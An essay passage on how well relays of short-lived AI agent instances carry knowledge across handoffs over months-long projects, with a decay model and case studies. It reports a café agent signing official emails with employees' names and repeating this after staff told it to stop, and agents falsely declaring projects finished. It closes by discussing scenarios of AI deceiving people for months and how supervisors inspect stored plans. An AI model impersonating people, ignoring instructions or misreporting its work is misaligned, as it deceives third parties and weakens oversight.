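In a comment on Ngo's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes defends the need for accumulated knowledge with an example from his own work. He spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. By the end he had developed concepts specific to that device. If somebody suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the good and bad effects and some remedies, even if the question was new. He thought language models would never do a month of such original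 work without new algorithms.

That prediction now looks too pessimistic. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. A staff member who is not a mathematician gave it the problem. The model first tried 650 ideas without success. When he told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The work took two sessions, so a project that might occupy people for months can be finished before an agent has to hand it to a successor. The planning campaign can't be shortened this way, because its pace depends on the committee and the lawyer.

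### What reaches the successor

Cowan and colleagues would object to the second step on the grounds that people leave most of this knowledge unwritten only because writing it down isn't worth the effort. That reason rarely applies to an AI instance. Their objection doesn't cover things that nobody has worked out, such as the impurity in Fogbank. The step is therefore more convincing about handoff notes than about full records, which can contain evidence for a pattern that no one has noticed.

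*Why we need continual learning*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, supports the claim that text is a poor substitute for learning. It compares language models to a man who can't form new memories and relies on tattooed notes and Polaroids. According to the essay, some researchers believe that such notes are enough when the answer already exists somewhere, but that a model must update its weights to discover something new. Byrnes similarly argues that no text in the context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, its much more capable successor.

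But an instance that takes over the wind-farm campaign already has the general ability that GPT-2 lacked. It needs to know about one council and one opponent, and it can learn a lot of that from text. In Liu's small worlds, a 50-word note raised a weak model's success rate from under 1 percent to almost 96 percent.

Patel himself rejects the third step for future AI firms, which he expects to copy experienced instances whole. Gou and colleagues showed that training can also put experience into a model's weights, though this helped far more with familiar tasks than new ones. Successors also inherit working tools, such as a calendar that correctly counts the clerk's 21 days.

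### A model of gains and losses

A simple model can show what it would mean for losses to build up. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its numbers in a real campaign. Suppose each session adds an amount of knowledge g, and a share r of the existing stock survives each handoff. The stock K after session n is then:

Kₙ = r × Kₙ₋₁ + g

This has the same form as the equation for forgetting in factories. The stock stops growing when each session adds exactly as much as the next handoff loses. Setting Kₙ and Kₙ₋₁ to the same value K gives the level at which this happens:

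K = r × K + g, so K = g / (1 − r)

The table measures the stock in sessions' worth of learning, with g equal to 1.

| Share that survives each handoff | Level at which the stock settles | Stock after 200 sessions | Sessions needed to reach 90% of that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 95% | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| 99% | 100 | 87 | 230 |
| 100% | No limit | 200 | – |

If 95 percent of the relay's knowledge survives each handover, the relay gets most of the way to its limit of twenty sessions' worth within two months and knows little more on the day of the vote. That is a serious handicap, but whether the relay can run the campaign depends on how much knowledge the campaign requires. Twenty sessions' worth may be plenty for a routine application but too little for a bitterly contested one.

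In this model, the words "however capable each one is" are wrong, because an instance that learns twice as much per session doubles the level at which the stock settles. Halving the loss from 5 to 2.5 percent also doubles it.

Handoffs also need not lose all knowledge at the same rate. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary knowledge survives each handoff, but the relay puts a tenth of what it learns on a list that every instance copies word for word. After 200 sessions, the list holds 20 sessions' worth of knowledge and the other notes hold 4.5, for a total of 24.5, compared with 5 without the list. The players in Tessler and colleagues' chains had a similar option, since they could leave the previous player's message unchanged.

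### Clues from different sessions

The model represents knowledge as a quantity that is gradually lost and whose units are interchangeable, so it fails when a rule depends on two particular observations.

To connect the lawyer's threats in sessions 31 and 88, for example, the later instance needs to know about the first offer of a site visit, and that detail must survive 57 handoffs. If a detail has a 95 percent chance of surviving each handoff, its chance of surviving all 57 is 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5 percent. At 99 percent per handoff, it is 56 percent. If the detail is lost, the later instance can't make the connection, however much other information it has received.

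The real odds are probably worse, because the first note may never have mentioned the offer. Liu's results suggest that access to the original records would help. Once a month, the company could give an instance all of the lawyer's letters and the replies, and ask it to look for patterns.

In the model, instances also learn the same amount in every session. In practice, an instance that already knows the lawyer pads his letters will learn more from the next letter. Early losses can therefore slow later learning, which the table doesn't show.

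### A long-lived agent forgets too

Keeping one session open for eight months would not solve the problem. The context window would fill up in the second week, and the harness would have to compact it. The long-lived agent would then depend on summaries, just as a successor does. The argument for a long-lived agent is therefore an argument for one that can keep months of experience in a usable form.

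Fresh instances can do better than one long-lived agent. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described two ways of running a long software project. One compacted the context so that the same session could continue, and the other cleared it and gave a new instance a structured handoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the engineers needed fresh instances. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer went back to one continuous session. Anthropic concludes more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

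Perfect memory is also less of an advantage when the world changes. Suppose 2 percent of the knowledge about the campaign becomes outdated between sessions. After 200 sessions, an agent that forgets nothing has 49 sessions' worth of knowledge that is still true. A relay that also loses 5 percent at each handoff has about 14.5. The long-lived agent's advantage is a little over threefold, compared with tenfold when nothing changes.

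### Software written over thousands of sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* still called consistent progress across many context windows an open problem. According to a summary of that post, ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the failures included instances that ran out of context halfway through a job and left broken code without explanation, and later instances that saw the existing work and wrongly declared the whole project finished.

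In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how a relay of 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of the Linux operating system.

Each agent started its session without context and had to get oriented. The agents kept files on the current state of the project, and when they were stuck on a fault, they often listed the approaches that had failed. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder. Most of the progress from one session was passed on as working code and tests, which the next agent could use without knowing their history.

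Late in the project, new features often broke ones that already worked. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but only partly succeeded. This resembles the decline of Naur's compiler, whose later maintainers had the code but not the understanding behind it. Carlini attributes the problem to the limits of the model's abilities, but without a comparable run by one long-lived agent, nobody can tell how much the handoffs contributed.

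Carlini himself was involved throughout, and he did the work that needed a view across many sessions. He wrote almost none of the compiler, but he watched for mistakes that the agents kept making and designed new tests to catch them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in Linux and overwrote each other's repairs, he devised a test that gave each of them different faults to fix.

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) chose a project that is harder to divide among agents. Its program predicts properties of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a small error in an early step shifts every later result. He therefore thought one agent working through the steps in order might suit the project better than a large team. The agent still relied on a progress file as its long-term memory. Mishra-Sharma stresses that this file must record which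 approaches failed and why, because otherwise later sessions try them again.

After a few days, the program agreed with an established one to within 1 percent, though not in every situation. Mishra-Sharma estimates that the work would have taken researchers months or years. He occasionally checked on progress and could redirect the agent. The agent spent hours on errors that a cosmologist would have spotted at once, so some of its trouble came from a lack of expertise rather than a lack of memory.

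The software trainer Jason Gorman is skeptical of such accounts. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), he argues that agents left alone for hours or days often fail without anyone noticing. One way to check is mutation testing, which plants faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. In the cases he looked into, it usually revealed a high chance that the code was broken and its owners didn't know. Carlini shares part of this worry, since people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done. A planning campaign has no tests, so a letter that offends the committee may look fine until the vote.

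### Shops and a café

AI-run businesses come closer to a campaign because customers, suppliers and staff react to what the agent does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original idea as an agent running a business with no human input. But Anthropic reports that even in the second phase of Project Vend, the agents needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward situations with customers.

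The shopkeeper, Claudius, had a note-taking tool from the start but still sold goods at a loss. In the second phase, the inventory system always displayed what each item had cost, so Claudius no longer had to remember the cost or think to look it up. Anthropic also added an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it was a poor substitute for an experienced colleague.

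Forgetting was more obvious at a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge in April 2026. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that Mona arranged contracts and permits but ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. On some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so there were no sandwiches. An Andon employee said the ordering problems probably arose because Mona forgot earlier orders once they left its context window.

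Other mistakes came from not knowing the place. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a more worrying case, in which Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name. After staff told it to stop, it did so again with another employee's name. Mona may have forgotten the instruction or ignored it.

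Luna, the AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, claims in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults its "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. But The Next Web reported that every important decision up to then had followed a prompt from a person. Two doctors who wanted to buy mugs from the shop exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Payment links failed, some instructions contradicted others, and Luna sometimes didn't reply.

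A list of orders, a calendar or a policy in the right place would have prevented many of these failures. They resemble the duplicate truck order in Afghanistan more than the loss of a skill that nobody could describe. The businesses therefore provide little evidence that relays fail because knowledge is tacit, but they do show that written knowledge is easily lost.

### Four hundred days in the AI Village

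In the AI Village, models from several companies share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. The project began in April 2025 and had reached day 419 by late May 2026. An agent takes about 40 actions, adds to its memory file and starts a new session. When the file gets too long, the agent has to shorten it. In Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Claude Opus 4.5 describes the result: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

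Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months and 16 goals. While the public could join the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. Later, without outsiders in the chat, they recruited 39 people for an experiment, but it had no control condition. The agents of late 2025 did much better than those of early 2025, which is more evidence that capability matters. However, a May 2026 post on the AI Village blog is titled "More capable AI, less money raised" and comments that it helps if the donors are human.

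Memory also preserved mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicked buttons, recorded the failures as faults in the software, and then expected more faults. It spent two weeks convinced it was trapped. A new instance without those notes might have tried the button again. Tekofsky points out that nobody can tell, because the Village runs only one copy of each model with one memory.

In other cases, an agent had the right information and didn't act on it. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), an AI-written summary that may contain errors, Claude Opus 4.7 sent the same feedback twice although its memory included an instruction to check for duplicates. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a program that blocks a message until the agent has filled in a short checklist. This is the same solution as building a convention into the harness.

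Each goal took between 20 and 80 hours of running time, so none of this is a single months-long campaign. Tekofsky also treats the results as evidence of what can happen, not as a controlled experiment.

### Scenarios that assume months of effort

Some scenarios of harm from AI require a system to pursue one aim for months. Ngo's essay offers a scale for thinking about these scenarios. It calls a system a t-AGI (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, the system beats most human experts who are given time t to do each task.

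| Time the experts have | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text |
| 1 hour | Diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo thinks staying coherent over time is very difficult, partly because long tasks take a model further from the situations it was trained on. In 2023 he judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs. He expected that at the end of 2025 the best people would still be better than AI at reliably pursuing a plan over several days.

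A year-long scenario does not necessarily need a 1-year AGI, because Ngo's scale, like METR's time horizon, measures how long a task takes people, not how long an AI instance has to run or remember. By Ngo's own argument, a system below the 1-year level could still do a year's work if the work divides into parts. He also expects the first system that reaches a given duration to be far better than any person at tasks a hundredth as long, so a relay's instances might be superb at each day's work and weak only at connecting one day's work to the next.

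A high score on short, tidy tasks does not prove that a model is dangerous. By May 2025 the best models completed roughly hour-long tasks about half the time in METR's tests, yet Ho (2025) still titled a piece *Where's my ten minute AGI?* Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

One way to judge a scenario is to ask what each instance would need from the one before. If every step leaves a result that the next instance can check, as in the compiler project, short sessions offer little protection. A scenario that depends on deceiving particular people for months is harder for a relay of short-lived instances, because one forgotten remark or contradictory email could make those people suspicious. Suspicious people also change their behaviour, so stored knowledge about them goes out of date.

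A relay of short-lived agents would probably do worse against resistance than it did in the field projects. Carlini repaired the agents' tests, the baristas in Stockholm explained about the eggs, and Andon's staff reminded Luna of its own policy. A system working against the people around it couldn't rely on such help. But most of these projects used models that are now several generations old, and a stronger model may need less correction.

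A relay also has to store a months-long plan somewhere. If the plan is in notes and logs, supervisors can read it, compare it with what the agents were supposed to do, and delete it. All three are much harder if a developer compacts the context into an encrypted item or trains the agents' experience into the weights.
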